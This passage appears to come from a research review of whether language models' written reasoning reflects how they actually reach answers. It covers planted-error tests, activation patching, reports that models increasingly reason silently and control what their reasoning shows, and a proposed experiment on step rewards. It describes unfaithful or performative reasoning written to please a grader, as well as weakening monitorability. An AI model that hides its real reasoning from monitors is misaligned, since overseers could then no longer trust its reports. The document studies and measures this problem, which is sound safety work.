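The figures are also doubtful. The set-up describes 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 76.7% in the discussion comes from 30 audited paths. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, because 96% requires at least 23 paths, 92% at least 12 and 20% at least five, for a total of at least 40.

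A larger test, *RFEval*, distinguishes open correction from silent correction. Han, Lee and Do (2026) had a language model write a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, then put this argument at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models. An output counted as faithful if the planted argument changed the later reasoning or the answer, and if the text never changed conclusions without identifying a reason. The model's original output, without the planted argument, also had to meet the second condition.

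By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most failures came from unexplained switches after the planted argument, for example when a model reasoned to the wrong answer and then stated the right one without pointing out any mistake. Open correction therefore can't explain most of these failures, although it might explain most of those in Project Ariadne.

Project Ariadne and RFEval disagree about mathematics. Mathematics had by far the fewest violations in Project Ariadne, but only 28% of mathematical outputs in RFEval were faithful, compared with 70% of outputs on legal questions. The results differ at least partly because the studies define faithfulness differently. Project Ariadne looked only at whether the answer changed, while RFEval also required a coherent account of the change. RFEval suggests that a problem with one valid route forces a model to correct the planted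 error, which it often does without mentioning it. A developer who used only one of these tests could misjudge where an agent's reasoning can be trusted.

### Changing the activations

Another weakness of editing text is that the model may follow the edited step even if it would not have relied on that step in an ordinary run. To measure how much difference this makes, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the written step unchanged and changed the model's activations at the place where it wrote the step.

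Their problems are chains of two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented words, so the models could not know the answers from training. The models had to write out the result of every lookup. If the Hawaii question took this form, the test would go as follows:

1. The model writes "Linda Lingle" as its first step and answers "Republican".
2. The researchers change the list so that the first lookup gives a different governor, a Democrat, and run the model again.
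3. They save the activations from the place where the model writes the new name.
4. They rerun the original problem and insert the saved activations where the model wrote "Linda Lingle". The text still has her name.
5. If the model now answers "Democratic", the step was load-bearing, meaning that its content was used to reach the answer.

Because the researchers know in advance which answer should appear, they can tell a step that carries information from a change that merely confuses the model. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

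| Change | Answers that switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| The same activations inserted at a random place | 11.3% |
| Activations at the original fact in the list | 83% |
| The written text of the step | 88.2% |

About three quarters of the written steps affected the answer, which is encouraging for auditing reasoning. Text editing gave a higher figure, by 11.4 points on matched cases. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for problems with two lookups, compared with 6.6 points for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating scores from text editing as upper limits.

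Some of the gap may instead come from the new method. Changing the original fact switched only 83% of answers, although the answer certainly depended on that fact, so inserting activations probably fails to detect some dependence. The true share of steps that affected the answer may lie between the two figures.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse, at 54.8%. Its share fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Two models from one family can't establish a trend. The task also favoured dependence on the written steps, because the models had no remembered answer to use instead. A search agent that already knows the governor's party could answer from memory.

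### Reasoning that does not appear in the path

A model's answer is most likely to depend on its written steps when the model needs to write in order to think, and frontier models need to do so less and less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests these models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee them are weakening. In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

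One of these properties is that hard problems require written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives estimates for mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes.

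OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some architectural changes. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

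A reward on visible steps affects the answer only if the agent uses what it writes. If a task is too hard for the agent to do without writing out its reasoning, it has to do some of the work in the text, so rewarding better text may improve that work. But an agent that can do the task silently can write whatever the grader prefers and reach its answer separately. On the Hawaii question, the agent may not need its think blocks, because connecting a governor's name to her party takes almost no reasoning.

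A model that can reason silently doesn't necessarily do so whenever it writes, and the figures concern mathematics, not search. Silent reasoning also can't supply a fact the model has never seen. An agent that needs a page published last week still has to send a query and read the result, and both appear in the path. Queries and passages should therefore remain informative for longer than the think blocks between them. The parts most at risk of becoming uninformative are the agent's judgements, such as why it trusted one source over another or stopped searching when it did.

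### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether step rewards change how agents reach their answers, researchers would have to train agents that differ only in those rewards, then test them in ways that none of the rewards used. They could start from one model and train four versions:

| Version | Reward in addition to the one for a right answer |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | None |
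| Path-reading | A judge's score for claims that the passages support |
| Masking | A score for how much hiding the results changes the next step |
| Shuffled | The judge's scores, assigned to attempts at random |

All four versions would use the same path format, because a new format can itself reduce measured fabrication, as SOAR's did. The shuffled version is included because extra scores might change an agent even if they carried no information, since GRPO can amplify any score that varies within a group. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run can be misleading, as it was with Su and colleagues' trust-label rewards.

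Some test questions should be ones the starting model can answer from memory, where a performative path is possible, and others should be about facts newer than its training data, where the agent has to search. Every version, with or without tools, would answer the same questions under the same instructions about guessing.

The main test would change one fact in one passage and let the agent continue from there. If other passages repeated the fact, the researchers would have to change those too, or a careful agent might reasonably reject the edit. Because any edit can alter an agent's later steps by chance, they would also change an irrelevant detail in the same passage and compute:

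Dependence = share of answers that change after the relevant edit − share that change after the irrelevant edit

If 70% of answers change after the relevant edits and 15% after the irrelevant ones, dependence is 55 percentage points. The researchers would separately record whether the agent adopted the planted fact, gave some other answer or declined to answer. They could apply the same test to the middle of a path by changing the governor's name in the first Hawaii passage and checking whether the agent's next query changes.

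Suppose the path-reading reward raises the share of supported claims from 60% to 80%. If dependence also rises, say from 55 points to 70, the reward changed how the agent reaches its answers. If it stays at 55, the reward mostly changed what the agent writes. The shuffled version should show no gain in either measure.

The differences between versions may be small, so the test may need many edits. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of answers that change takes about 1,500 independent edits per version at the usual standard (80% power at the 5% level). Testing every version on the same questions can reduce this number.

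Researchers could then run the reasoning tests on the same agents. They would insert activations at the steps where an agent states what it learned from a passage, which requires open models. They would also have the agent answer with its think blocks suppressed. If accuracy didn't fall, the agent could manage without the blocks, and better-looking blocks would be weak evidence of better reasoning. Repeating the whole experiment with larger models would show whether any benefit shrinks as silent reasoning improves.

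### The nearest existing studies

Search-G1's evaluation comes closest to testing whether the recorded path produced the answer, because it compared agents trained with different rewards on a fact-replacement test that no reward had used. Even the untrained agent nearly always changed its answer when the facts were replaced, so questions on which the model has strong memories, like those in *FIDES*, might reveal larger differences between the agents. MedAgent-R1's evaluation replaced all the search results at once, and CIPO's relied mainly on a judge that read the paths.

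Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training, but the models did not use search. The table shows the share of faithful outputs in RFEval.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised training | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered both models' scores by more than 10 points. A version of MiMo-7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 58.74%, so the drop may depend on the order or combination of stages. Han and colleagues note that current rewards of this kind mainly score format and correct answers. They also found that an existing reward for reasoning steps averaged 0.63 for coherent outputs and 0.67 for incoherent ones, so adding it would not have rewarded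 a model for becoming more coherent.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, followed the second half of the design by training on one faithfulness test and evaluating on others. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question, scored them with one test, and trained three models to prefer the highest-scoring one. Some of the tests cut the written reasoning short, added a mistake, rephrased it or replaced it with filler, and then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. Another made the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checked whether its answer changed.

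Gains on one test often failed to carry over to another. Training the models on one way of damaging the text improved their scores on another way in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. Training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving scores on the text-based tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. These models answered multiple-choice questions without searching, and they learned from fixed examples instead of through reinforcement learning. Still, an agent trained to respond properly when its search results are hidden may not do so when they are false, so a developer would need to test for both.
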